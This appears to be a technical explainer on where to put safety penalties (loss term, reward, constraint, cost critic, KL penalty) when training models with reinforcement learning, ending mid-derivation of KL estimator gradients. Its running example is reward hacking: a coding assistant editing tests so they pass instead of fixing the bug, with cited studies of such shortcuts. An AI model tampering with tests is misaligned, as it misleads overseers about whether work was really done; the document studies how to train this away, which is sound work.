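# Safety Penalties in the Training Loss and in the Reward

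## How a safety penalty reaches a model's behaviour

A safety penalty is a part of a machine-learning system's training objective that makes unsafe behaviour count against the system. Designers use one when the main objective permits behaviour they do not want, such as a robot straining its motors to finish its route, a chatbot answering a dangerous question thoroughly, or a coding agent cheating on its tests. They can add the penalty to the loss, the quantity that training lowers by adjusting the model's parameters, or subtract it from the reward, the score that a model earns for the behaviour it tries in reinforcement learning. They can also limit how much unsafe behaviour is allowed instead of setting a penalty for it, or train a separate network to predict future unsafe behaviour. These choices are mathematically identical under some conditions, but under others they produce different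 parameter updates and therefore different models.

### A coding assistant and its tests

Suppose a coding assistant, a language model with access to a software repository, receives a bug report and some failing tests. It earns a reward of 1 if the tests pass at the end and 0 if they fail. It can earn the reward of 1 either by repairing the code or by editing the tests so that they pass whatever the code does.

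Agents in training do find shortcuts to reward, a problem known as reward hacking. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, lists several that can earn a positive reward, including modifying the tests or the verifier, retrieving the original fix, and overfitting to visible tests. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes agents that find a published solution and build their patch from it. It warns that training can reinforce reward hacking, so that scores rise while real performance does not. According to *The Verification Horizon*, hardening the environment before training cannot remove every shortcut, because some depend on how the agent gathers information. A penalty can be used to discourage those that remain.

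The assistant is a *policy*, a rule that gives a probability to every possible next *action* in each situation, or *state*. The policy is written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) describes a language model's action $a_t$ as the next token (a word or piece of a word) and its state $s_t$ as the text so far. For the assistant, that text includes its tools' output.

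A *trajectory*, $\tau$, is one complete attempt at the bug, from first token to last. The *return* $R(\tau)$ is the sum of the rewards along it, often with later rewards discounted. Here the only reward comes from the final test run, so the return is 1 or 0. A separate measure, the *cost* $c$, tracks unsafe behaviour. A script compares the test files before and after the attempt and records a total cost $C(\tau)$ of 1 if the assistant changed them and 0 if it did not.

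Training software computes a *gradient*, the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to every parameter, and moves each parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. This is straightforward for ordinary text prediction because the loss is a formula in the model's probabilities. But the return comes from a test run, which has no derivative, and neither does the file-comparison script.

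### The gradient of reward minus cost

Reinforcement learning gets round this by differentiating the probability of the behaviour instead of its score. The designer wants to maximise

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau)-\lambda C(\tau)\right],$$

the average, over the attempts the policy would produce, of return minus weighted cost. The penalty weight $\lambda$ fixes how much reward one unit of cost is worth.

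The parameters enter this expression in only one place, the probability $p_\theta(\tau)$ of each trajectory. A particular attempt has the same return and the same cost whichever model produced it. So

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_\tau \nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau)\,\left[R(\tau)-\lambda C(\tau)\right].$$

Nobody can sum over every possible attempt. But $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$, and substituting this turns the sum back into an average, which a batch of samples can estimate:

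$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\left(R(\tau)-\lambda C(\tau)\right)\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)\right].$$

The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's own transition probabilities. The logarithm makes that product a sum, and the environment's terms do not contain $\theta$, so they drop out:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\left(R(\tau)-\lambda C(\tau)\right)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right].$$

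This is the *policy gradient*. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) derives it for reward alone. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) uses the version with the cost subtracted from the reward, to keep simulated robots from using too much motor torque.

Each vector $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ points in the direction that makes the sampled action more probable. The bracket in front is a number that scales or reverses this vector. The cost appears only in that bracket, and training uses its value without differentiating through it. The cost can therefore come from a script, a human label or another model.

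A one-parameter version of the assistant makes the consequences easy to see. Suppose it tampers with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and otherwise attempts an honest repair, which works 40% of the time. Tampering always passes the tests. The expected reward after the penalty is $0.4(1-p)+(1-\lambda)p$, and its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is

$$p(1-p)(0.6-\lambda).$$

A penalty of $\lambda=0.3$ lowers the reward for every tampered attempt, but training still makes tampering more common because tampering earns 0.6 more than honest work before the penalty. Tampering becomes less common only when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.6. The gradient also contains the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of tampering. If the assistant tampers once in a thousand attempts, the gradient almost vanishes because training rarely samples a case to penalise.

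### Advantages, critics and GRPO

Updates based on raw returns are noisy. If nearly every attempt at an easy bug earns 1, training raises the probability of nearly everything the assistant did. The usual remedy is to subtract from the return a baseline that depends on the state but not on the action. This leaves the average gradient unchanged, because action probabilities sum to one and the derivative of a constant is zero. A good baseline is the average return the policy would earn from that state. A network trained to predict this average is called a *critic*, and the return that followed an action minus this average is the action's *advantage*, $A$. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

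A critic for a language model is expensive, typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to do without it. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each against the rest:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

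In the basic version every token of a response receives the same advantage. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. Four are enough to show what a penalty does. Say the assistant makes four attempts at one bug: one honest repair that passes, two honest repairs that fail, and one attempt that tampers and passes. Subtracting $\lambda C$ from the rewards gives these advantages:

| Attempt | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 100 |
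|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest repair, passes | +1.00 | +1.73 | +1.41 | +0.59 |
| Each honest repair that fails | −1.00 | −0.58 | 0.00 | +0.57 |
| Tampers, passes | +1.00 | −0.58 | −1.41 | −1.73 |

Without a penalty, training reinforces tampering as strongly as the real fix. At $\lambda = 1$, tampering gets the same reward as an honest failure, and at $\lambda = 2$ it gets the lowest reward in the group. At $\lambda = 100$, the tampered attempt widens the spread of rewards so much that honest success and honest failure get almost the same advantage, and the assistant learns little about repairing code. If all four attempts involve tampering, their rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and no value of $\lambda$ affects that batch.

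The left-hand column resembles the experiment in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), which used 500 steps of GRPO on programming problems, with four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The reward combined a pass signal from an evaluator that the models could exploit with a small formatting check. A stricter evaluator graded the same programs, but only as an audit. The experimenters could therefore measure the hacking, but the measurement did not enter the gradient, which corresponds to $\lambda=0$.

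### Four places for the penalty

**A loss term** goes directly into the quantity that training differentiates:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{RL}}(\theta)+\lambda\,g(\theta).$$

Here $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss and $g$ must be a differentiable function of the parameters, so it has to be built from the model's own probabilities or internal activations. The output of the file-comparison script can't serve as $g$ because it is computed from text that the model has already produced. Its derivative with respect to the parameters is zero, so adding it would change the value of the loss but not the update.

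In the one-parameter example, the designer could use the loss term $g=-\log(1-p)$, which grows as tampering becomes more likely. Its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $p$, while that of a reward penalty is $p(1-p)$. If the assistant tampers 99% of the time, the loss term therefore pushes against tampering a hundred times harder than a reward penalty of equal weight. But to use the loss term, the designer must be able to write down the probability of tampering. This is easy for a single choice but hard for a thousand-token session, because many different commands can end in an altered test file. The script can detect the altered file after the fact, whichever commands were used.

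**A reward penalty** changes the score before the policy gradient sees it:

$$r'_t=r_t-\lambda c_t.$$

Everything in the derivation above applies. Its influence stops at behaviour that turns up in the samples.

**A constraint** replaces the price with a limit $d$ on expected cost:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[C(\tau)]\le d.$$

For the assistant, $d=0.001$ would allow one tampered attempt in a thousand. The standard way to train against a limit is to fold it into a single expression, the Lagrangian, which *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes for language models in essentially this form:

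$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)-\lambda\left(C(\tau)-d\right)\right].$$

Training adjusts the policy's parameters to raise this quantity. The weight $\lambda$, now called a multiplier, rises while the average cost exceeds the limit and falls while the cost is below it. *Safe RLHF* (2023) applied this scheme to chatbots. It used one model trained on human judgements of helpfulness to supply the reward, and another trained on judgements of harm to supply the cost.

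Multiplying out the bracket gives $\mathbb{E}[R-\lambda C]+\lambda d$. The last term does not contain $\theta$, so for any given $\lambda$ the Lagrangian and the reward penalty have the same policy gradient. A reward penalty with a fixed weight is therefore a Lagrangian whose multiplier is held constant. Tessler and colleagues treat it that way in their experiments, comparing their adaptive multiplier with constant values of $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ fixed, the limit $d$ no longer affects training, and whether the final policy respects it depends on how well the designer guessed the weight.

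**A separate cost critic** predicts future cost in the way that an ordinary critic predicts future reward:

$$V_c(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}c_k\ \middle|\ s_t=s\right].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant costs count for less. Training uses the critic's estimate to compute a cost advantage $A_c$ and updates the policy with $A_r-\lambda A_c$, where $A_r$ is the advantage for reward. The weight or multiplier $\lambda$ still determines how heavily training penalises unsafe behaviour. If the assistant tends to edit the tests some time after giving up on the bug, a good cost critic predicts higher cost from the moment it gives up, so training can discourage giving up as well. With perfect estimates, one critic trained on $r-\lambda c$ would give the same result as separate reward and cost critics, because expected values add. Real critics make errors,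 so the two arrangements can give different results.

Critics also provide an exception to the rule that nothing is differentiated through the cost. Some methods for robots use a deterministic policy that outputs a continuous action, such as a torque. Murphy shows that the policy's gradient in these methods passes through the critic, using the derivative of the critic's prediction with respect to the action. If the critic predicted cost, the policy would receive the derivative of that learned estimate as well as its value, but not the derivative of the measured cost. The method requires continuous actions, and tokens are discrete.

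### The KL penalty and its two homes

Most training of language models by reinforcement learning already contains a penalty of another kind. The *KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}.$$

The *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of the model, usually from just before reinforcement learning began. The divergence is zero when the two agree and grows large when the policy gives high probability to tokens to which the reference model assigned low probability. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a KL penalty to a reference policy as the most popular safeguard against over-optimising the reward as of 2026. The penalty measures distance from the reference model, not harm. It therefore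 discourages frequent test editing if the reference model seldom edits tests, but if the reference model already tampers with them, it makes that behaviour harder to train away.

Unlike the output of the file-comparison script, the KL divergence can go in either the reward or the loss. The log-ratio of a sampled token is a number, which the designer can subtract from the reward, and it is also a differentiable function of the parameters. Early work chose the reward. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 on human comparisons of texts and used the modified reward

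$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, with the KL weight $\beta$ either fixed or adjusted during training to hold the divergence near a target. The log-ratio depends on the parameters, but the policy gradient treats it like any other reward, as a fixed number attached to a sample.

GRPO popularised putting the KL term in the loss. *DeepSeekMath* moved the term there from the reward and gave it a weight of 0.04. Its stated reason was that this makes the group advantages simpler to compute. The model was tested on mathematics benchmarks, which do not measure safety. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) treats an objective containing the KL term as the standard GRPO update. Patel traces the use of a KL term in the loss to Trust Region Policy Optimization, a 2015 method, although there it measured the distance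 from the model as it was before the current round of updates, not from a permanent reference.

Designers often combine placements. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) states the objective of safe training from human feedback as reward minus a KL penalty, subject to a limit on expected cost. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which trains models that read images as well as text, includes its KL term in both the reward and the cost and estimates a separate advantage for each. A multiplier adjusts the balance between them, and a further loss term from an earlier training stage helps preserve existing abilities. If a model trained this way tampers less than before, the cause may be the multiplier or the pull of a well-behaved reference model, and a designer cannot tell which from the final tampering rate alone.

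## Choosing between the loss and the reward

In a one-step task, a designer can often move a penalty between the loss and the reward without changing the average update. In a task with several steps, the placement determines which of the policy's choices the penalty affects. A reward penalty lowers the return of every action that led up to the unsafe behaviour, so training discourages those earlier actions too. A loss term is computed at the states the policy visited, with those states held fixed, so it changes only the choice made in each state. If an earlier decision made the harm unavoidable, the loss term does not discourage that decision.

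### A two-state example

A policy starts in state A, where it has two actions. "Left" gives a reward of 1 and leads to state B, whose only action has a safety cost of 1. "Right" gives a reward of 0.8, has no safety cost and ends the task. The penalty weight $\lambda$ is 0.5.

With a reward penalty, left is worth $1-0.5\times 1=0.5$ and right is worth 0.8. Let $p$ be the probability of going left, controlled by a single parameter as in the tampering example. The expected return is $0.5p+0.8(1-p)$, and its derivative with respect to that parameter is $-0.3\,p(1-p)$. Training lowers $p$ until the policy nearly always goes right.

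Now suppose the designer puts the same cost in the loss. A natural differentiable version is the expected cost of the policy's choice in each visited state:

$$g(s)=\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,c(s,a).$$

Neither action at A carries a penalty, so $g(A)=0$ whatever the policy does. The only action at B has probability 1, so $g(B)=1$ whatever the parameters are. Both derivatives are therefore zero, which leaves only the gradient of the reward, $+0.2\,p(1-p)$, and the policy learns to go left. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 500 would make the recorded loss much larger but wouldn't change any parameter update.

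The policy's total expected cost is $p$, because it reaches B with probability $p$ and pays 1 there. Differentiating that quantity would discourage going left. But software that computes a loss on a batch treats the visited states as data, and does not differentiate the probability of having reached them. The policy gradient does account for that probability. For a penalty $g$ that depends on the policy's own probabilities, the full gradient of reward minus penalty is

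$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\left(\sum_{k\ge t}r_k-\lambda\sum_{k>t}g(s_k)\right)-\lambda\sum_t\nabla_\theta g(s_t)\right].$$

A penalty in the loss contributes only $-\lambda\sum_t\nabla_\theta g(s_t)$. Putting the penalty in the reward adds the sum over later states, $k>t$, which makes an action less likely when high penalties tend to follow it.

*Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) shows that many policy gradient algorithms handle KL and entropy penalties incorrectly. They add only the derivative of the penalty at each visited state, which is not the correct gradient of the penalised return. The paper compares the KL penalty to a penalty on "mental effort". The common version penalises an action for the effort it takes now but ignores the effort it will make necessary later. Similarly, the KL term that *DeepSeekMath* moved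 into the loss penalises each token without accounting for how that token affects later penalties.

### Passing blame to earlier actions

Credit assignment means working out which earlier actions contributed to a later result. If the coding assistant gives up on a repair and later edits the tests, a reward penalty can discourage both actions, while a loss term on the editing command can discourage only the edit.

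A critic passes the penalty back one step at a time. The value of an action is its immediate reward, minus its weighted cost, plus the discounted value of the next state:

$$Q(s,a)=r-\lambda c+\gamma V(s').$$

In the example, B is worth $-0.5$, so with no discounting left is worth $1-0.5=0.5$, as before.

Discounting limits how far back the penalty can affect decisions. If the penalty comes $k$ steps after the policy goes left, it lowers the return from going left by $0.5\,\gamma^k$, and it changes the decision only if that amount exceeds 0.2. With $\gamma=0.99$, this holds for delays of up to 91 steps. With a longer delay, the policy goes left again, even though the penalty is in the reward and the harm is just as large. A designer who expects harm late in a long session therefore needs a discount factor close to 1 or a larger penalty weight.

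A penalty in the reward also adds noise because it applies to actions that came before the tampering. One tampered attempt lowers the return of everything the assistant did before the edit, including reading the bug report. This averages out over many attempts, since the assistant also reads the report when it does not tamper. Basic GRPO is even less precise because it gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, including tokens after the edit. A loss term avoids this problem because it directly differentiates the probability of choosing to tamper.

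### The theory of regularised decision processes

A branch of theory covers penalties on the policy that training passes back in this way. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard formal model of states, actions and rewards, and from its *Bellman operator*, a rule that updates the estimated value of each state using the values of the states that follow. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) defines an operator that subtracts the log-ratio between the policy and a baseline policy at every step. *A Convergence Result for Regularized Actor-Critic Methods* (2019) summarises a more general version:

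$$[T_{\pi,\Omega}v](s)=[T_\pi v](s)-\Omega(\pi(\cdot\mid s)).$$

Here $T_\pi$ is the ordinary operator, $v$ is the current value estimate, and $\Omega$ is a penalty on the policy's probabilities in state $s$. The theory requires $\Omega$ to be differentiable and strongly convex, meaning curved enough to have a single lowest point.

The values still converge when the penalty is added. Applying the operator to two different estimates adds the same penalty to both, because the penalty depends on the policy and not on the estimate. The penalty therefore cancels when one result is subtracted from the other, and each pass shrinks the gap between the estimates to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. Repeated passes lead to the same answer from any starting point, so each policy has exactly one set of regularised values. *Fast Regularized Policy Mirror Descent with One-Step TD Updates* (2026)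 builds on this property.

For a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the theory also shows how the final policies differ. Under either placement, the policy that balances value against the penalty in each state has the form

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\left(Q(s,a)/\beta\right).$$

$Q$ includes the KL penalties from later steps when the penalty is in the reward, but is just the ordinary expected return when the penalty is only in the loss. The resulting policies agree when an action has no effect on later penalties, but they can differ a great deal when it does.

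This convergence holds for any weight, however large, when the values are exact. A neural network has to learn those values from samples, and a very large penalty can make that difficult.

### When a loss term does better

In the two-state example, the policy can avoid the cost only by staying away from B. Suppose B also has a safe action with zero reward and zero cost. The best policy now goes left and then takes the safe action, for a return of 1.

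Let $q$ be the probability of the costly action at B. Under a reward penalty, going left is worth $1-0.5q$, which is less than 0.8 whenever $q$ is above 0.4. If $q$ starts at 0.9, training first teaches the policy to avoid B, so it collects fewer samples from which it could learn the safe action there. A loss term equal to $q$ acts directly on the choice at B and keeps left the better action at A, so the policy continues to visit B and learns to behave safely there. Similarly, a reward penalty could teach the coding assistant to avoid hard bugs, whereas with a loss term on the forbidden command it would keep trying to fix them honestly.

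A passed-back penalty or bonus can also change how long the policy takes. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) studies soft actor-critic, an algorithm for controlling robots that gives a bonus for entropy, the randomness of the policy's actions. The algorithm adds this bonus to both the policy's objective and the values the critic learns. The bonus encourages exploration and is unrelated to safety, but the choice of where to put it is the same.

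The simplest test was a chain of five positions. The agent lost 0.05 reward at every step until it reached the far end, where the episode finished. At the start of training, a random policy earned an entropy bonus of about 0.14 per step, so it gained about 0.09 for each step it stayed in the chain. With a fixed bonus weight, the standard algorithm made almost no progress. A version with entropy only in the policy's objective learned to finish. When episodes had no end, every version found the best behaviour.

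In a second task, a two-legged robot had to walk to a distant goal. One policy trained with the standard algorithm did the splits and stayed on the ground, which prolonged the episode and collected more of the entropy bonus. Yu and colleagues found that leaving entropy out of the critic gave comparable or better performance over a large set of control tasks. Two earlier, much smaller comparisons, mostly on Atari games, had shown little or no clear benefit from including entropy.

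A penalty has the opposite sign, so it favours ending the task early. Yu and colleagues note that a negative entropy bonus can make an agent finish too soon. Similarly, a coding assistant that loses a little reward for every risky command could learn to submit an unfinished patch. The measured penalty would fall, and the designer might mistake this for safer work.

### Comparisons in offline reinforcement learning

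Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed record of past behaviour, without letting it try new actions. The critic often overestimates actions that are missing from the record, and the policy then learns to prefer them. A common remedy is to penalise distance from the *behaviour policy*, the policy that produced the record. Researchers can put this penalty in the loss or in the reward, and several have compared the results.

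Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, called the two options *value penalty* and *policy regularisation*. Both subtract the distance $D$ from the objective that the policy maximises in each state:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s,a)-\alpha D\left(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi_b(\cdot\mid s)\right)\right],$$

where $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy and $\alpha$ the weight. The value penalty also subtracts it from the target that the critic learns to predict:

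$$r+\gamma\left(Q(s',a')-\alpha D\left(\pi(\cdot\mid s'),\pi_b(\cdot\mid s')\right)\right).$$

Policy regularisation leaves the distance out of this target, so the critic predicts ordinary return and the penalty acts as a loss term.

The experiments used the simulated robots Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. For each robot, the researchers recorded five datasets of a million steps from a partly trained policy, with different amounts and kinds of added noise. They tried four measures of distance: maximum mean discrepancy, KL divergence computed directly, KL divergence estimated with an extra network, and Wasserstein distance.

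The value penalty earned the higher return in 67 of the 80 matched pairs of results. With directly computed KL divergence, its average advantage ranged from about 2% on HalfCheetah to 17% on Hopper. With Wasserstein distance on Walker2d, however, policy regularisation did better on four of the five datasets.

Wu and colleagues describe the value penalty as slightly better overall but slightly more sensitive to its settings. They chose the best of 30 combinations of learning rate and weight for each variant by testing policies in the simulator. A designer with only recorded data could not run these tests, and the critic's predictions were a poor guide to which policy was best. The scores support passing a penalty back to earlier actions, but they measure return, meaning how well the robots moved, and not harm.

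Li, Yang and Luo (2020), in *FOCAL*, had more trouble with the value penalty. They trained policies offline to adapt to families of related tasks, such as running forwards or backwards. On complex tasks like Ant, training usually converged only when the value penalty had an extremely large weight. The Ant experiment used a weight of one million, while an experiment that trained a walking robot with policy regularisation used a weight of 50.

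Large penalty weights are especially troublesome in a critic because penalties add up over time. These experiments used a discount factor of 0.99, so a constant penalty at every step can lower the critic's prediction by as much as 100 times the penalty's size. The Ant critic learned very large negative values, and the gradients of its loss exploded. When those gradients also trained the network that identified the current task, that network often learned poorly. On the walking robot, policy regularisation kept the critic's predictions close to the true return of about 200.

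These two cases involve different robots, so they are not a controlled comparison. The Ant critic eventually converged, and Li and colleagues kept the value penalty for their main Ant result. Still, the Ant run shows a practical drawback of placing the penalty in the reward. The critic has to learn the penalty as well as the task, and a large penalty can hide differences in task reward.

### Separate weights for the policy and the critic

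The value penalty of Wu and colleagues uses the same weight in the policy's objective and in the critic's target. Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, gave each its own weight and tuned both. They then removed one feature at a time and measured the average normalised score across three groups of simulated robot tasks:

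| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Separate weights for policy and critic | 72.2 |
| One shared weight | 71.6 |
| No penalty in the critic | 71.5 |
| No penalty on the policy | 11.4 |

The penalty on the policy accounted for almost all of the effect because of how the critic's target is defined. The target includes the penalty for the next action, so the critic's value for the current action covers later penalties but not the current one. Only the policy's objective includes the penalty for the current action. Without that term, the policy is not directly penalized for choosing an action far from the data.

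In these tasks, the immediate part of the penalty mattered far more than the delayed part, which makes sense for a penalty on distance from recorded data because the policy incurs it as soon as it chooses an unusual action. In the two-state example, however, all of the harm is delayed, so a penalty on the current choice has no effect. The small effect of the critic's penalty in these experiments is therefore not evidence that delayed harm can be ignored.

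The critic's penalty was also easy to drop later. When Tarasov and colleagues continued training with live interaction, they removed the critic's penalty and gradually halved the policy's.

Other evidence on penalising the policy alone is harder to interpret. *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (2025) tested TD3+BC, an older method that penalises only the policy, on rewards inferred from expert demonstrations, and found that it learned poorly. But TD3+BC also used smaller networks and batches than the newer method, lacked layer normalisation and had an untuned weight, so it is unclear whether the missing critic penalty caused the poor result.

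### InstructGPT and data outside the policy's reach

A designer can also compute a loss term on text that the policy would never produce during reinforcement learning. The robot experiments do not test this advantage.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human preferences. This training made the model worse on several standard language tests, including the reading-comprehension tests SQuADv2 and DROP. The researchers tried to restore its performance using the objective

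$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{pretraining}}\left[\log\pi_\theta(x)\right].$$

The KL penalty, with weight $\beta$, is part of the reward. The last term, with weight $\kappa$, is part of the loss and raises the probability the model assigns to documents from GPT-3's pretraining data. Lambert presents the same construction as a general way to keep a model close to a chosen dataset.

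On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, setting $\kappa$ to 20 or more reversed the decline on both tests, and a suitable value did so with little loss of reward on held-out prompts. A single value of 27.8 worked well for models from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters. The researchers then set $\kappa$ to zero and raised $\beta$ instead. Even with $\beta$ at 2.0, 100 times the default, the KL penalty did not restore performance, and it caused a large drop in reward.

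The results for the largest model show how much the pretraining term recovered. These are F1 scores, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, for prompts that included a few worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | Preference training | With pretraining term |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |

In this comparison, the pretraining term was in the loss and used pretraining data, while the KL penalty was in the reward and was measured on responses to customers' prompts, few of which resembled a reading-comprehension test. The researchers concluded that the pretraining data were critical. The experiment therefore shows the value of being able to train on text from outside the policy's own samples, which a reward penalty cannot do. It does not show that a KL penalty would have worked better in the loss.

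The pretraining term also had drawbacks. At the chosen amount of pretraining data, training took twice as long. The term may also have restored some unwanted behaviour. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, preference training raised the 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from GPT-3's 0.312 to 0.546 with one standard prompt, but adding the pretraining term lowered it to 0.297. The largest model's score fell only from 0.755 to 0.712. A loss term of this kind trains the model to imitate everything in the chosen data, so a designer concerned with safety has to choose the data with that in mind.

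The designer could train the coding assistant on recordings of honest repairs. The recordings supply a gradient in every batch, even when the assistant tampers too rarely for a reward penalty to have much effect. But they discourage tampering only indirectly, by making honest repairs more likely in similar situations.

### Matching the placement to the signal

A safety signal that isn't differentiable has to go in the reward. When the signal is differentiable, the designer can put it in either the loss or the reward, and the choice depends mainly on whether the policy can still avoid the harm at the point where the penalty applies. A probe, a small classifier that detects a concept from the model's internal activations, gives a differentiable score, but training on a loss built from that score changes the activations the probe relies on.

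A designer can also use both a loss term for the current choice and a reward penalty for its later consequences. Separate weights let the designer strengthen one without making the other too strong. The advice on delay in the table below rests mainly on the mathematics, because the robot experiments measured return, not harm.

| Available signal | Differentiable? | Is the harm delayed? | Favoured placement |
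|---|---|---|---|
| A script, human label or outside model that scores sampled behaviour | No | No | Reward |
| The same kind of score, where earlier actions lead to the harm | No | Yes | Reward, with a discount factor close to 1 |
| The probability of a known unsafe action, where a safe alternative is available | Yes | No | Loss |
| The probability of a known unsafe action, where earlier choices make it hard to avoid | Yes | Yes | Reward, with an optional loss term for the current choice |
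| Distance from a trusted policy, where each action has little effect on later distance | Yes | No | Loss |
| Distance from a trusted policy, where one action leads to states with large later distances | Yes | Yes | Reward and loss, with separate weights |
| Recorded safe behaviour in situations that training rarely samples | Yes | No | Loss |

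## Keeping a model close to a reference model

A KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model over every response the policy might give. There are too many responses to add up, so training software estimates the divergence from the ones it samples. The designer must choose a formula for the estimate and decide whether to put it in the loss or the reward. One common formula applies no penalty when it is put in the loss, even though the KL value in the training log looks reasonable.

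### Three estimates of one divergence

Take a single choice first, where the model gives one answer $y$ and stops. Write $\delta$ for the ratio $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$. Practitioners use three estimates, which go back to a blog post by Schulman (2020), *Approximating KL Divergence*:

$$K_1=-\log\delta,\qquad K_2=\tfrac12(\log\delta)^2,\qquad K_3=\delta-1-\log\delta.$$

K1 is the quantity averaged in the definition of the divergence, so its expected value is exactly the divergence. Individual values are noisy, and *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* points out that the estimate can be negative, although the true divergence never is. K2 is never negative and usually varies less, but its expected value is not the divergence. K3 adds $\delta-1$ to K1. This term has an expected value of zero, because $\sum_y\pi_\theta\cdot\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta=1$,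 so K3 has the same expected value as K1. K3 is also never negative, because $\log\delta$ never exceeds $\delta-1$.

Suppose a model can answer a dangerous question safely or unsafely. The reference model gives the safe answer with probability 0.9 and the unsafe one with probability 0.1, and training has moved the policy to 0.5 for each. The true divergence is 0.51.

| Estimate | If the sample is safe | If the sample is unsafe | Average |
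|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | −0.59 | 1.61 | 0.51 |
| K2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.73 |
| K3 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.51 |

K3 looks like the best of the three, and GRPO uses it in the loss. Training then uses only the estimate's derivative, but the usual justification for K3 is about the estimate's value. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, repeats that K3 has lower variance and stays non-negative, which helps to stabilise training.

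### What each estimate does to the gradient

The parameters appear twice in the divergence, once in the probability of each answer and once inside the logarithm. The product rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}+1\right)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\right].$$

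The 1 drops out because the probabilities always sum to one. This is the gradient the designer wants.

When the loss includes a KL estimate, the software treats the sampled answer as fixed data and differentiates only the estimate's formula. Tang and Munos (2025) worked out the gradient each formula gives in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*.

The derivative of K1 is $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, which does not depend on the reference model and averages to zero. Differentiating K1 in the loss therefore adds noise but no penalty. K1 does work as a penalty in the reward, because the policy gradient multiplies its value by $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, which reproduces the formula above.

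The derivative of K2 is $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, which is the intended gradient even though K2 gives the wrong value for the divergence. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats K1 in the reward and K2 in the loss as interchangeable, as long as the samples come from the current policy.

For K3, the derivative is $(1-\delta)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. The first part averages to zero as before, which leaves

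$$-\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta).$$

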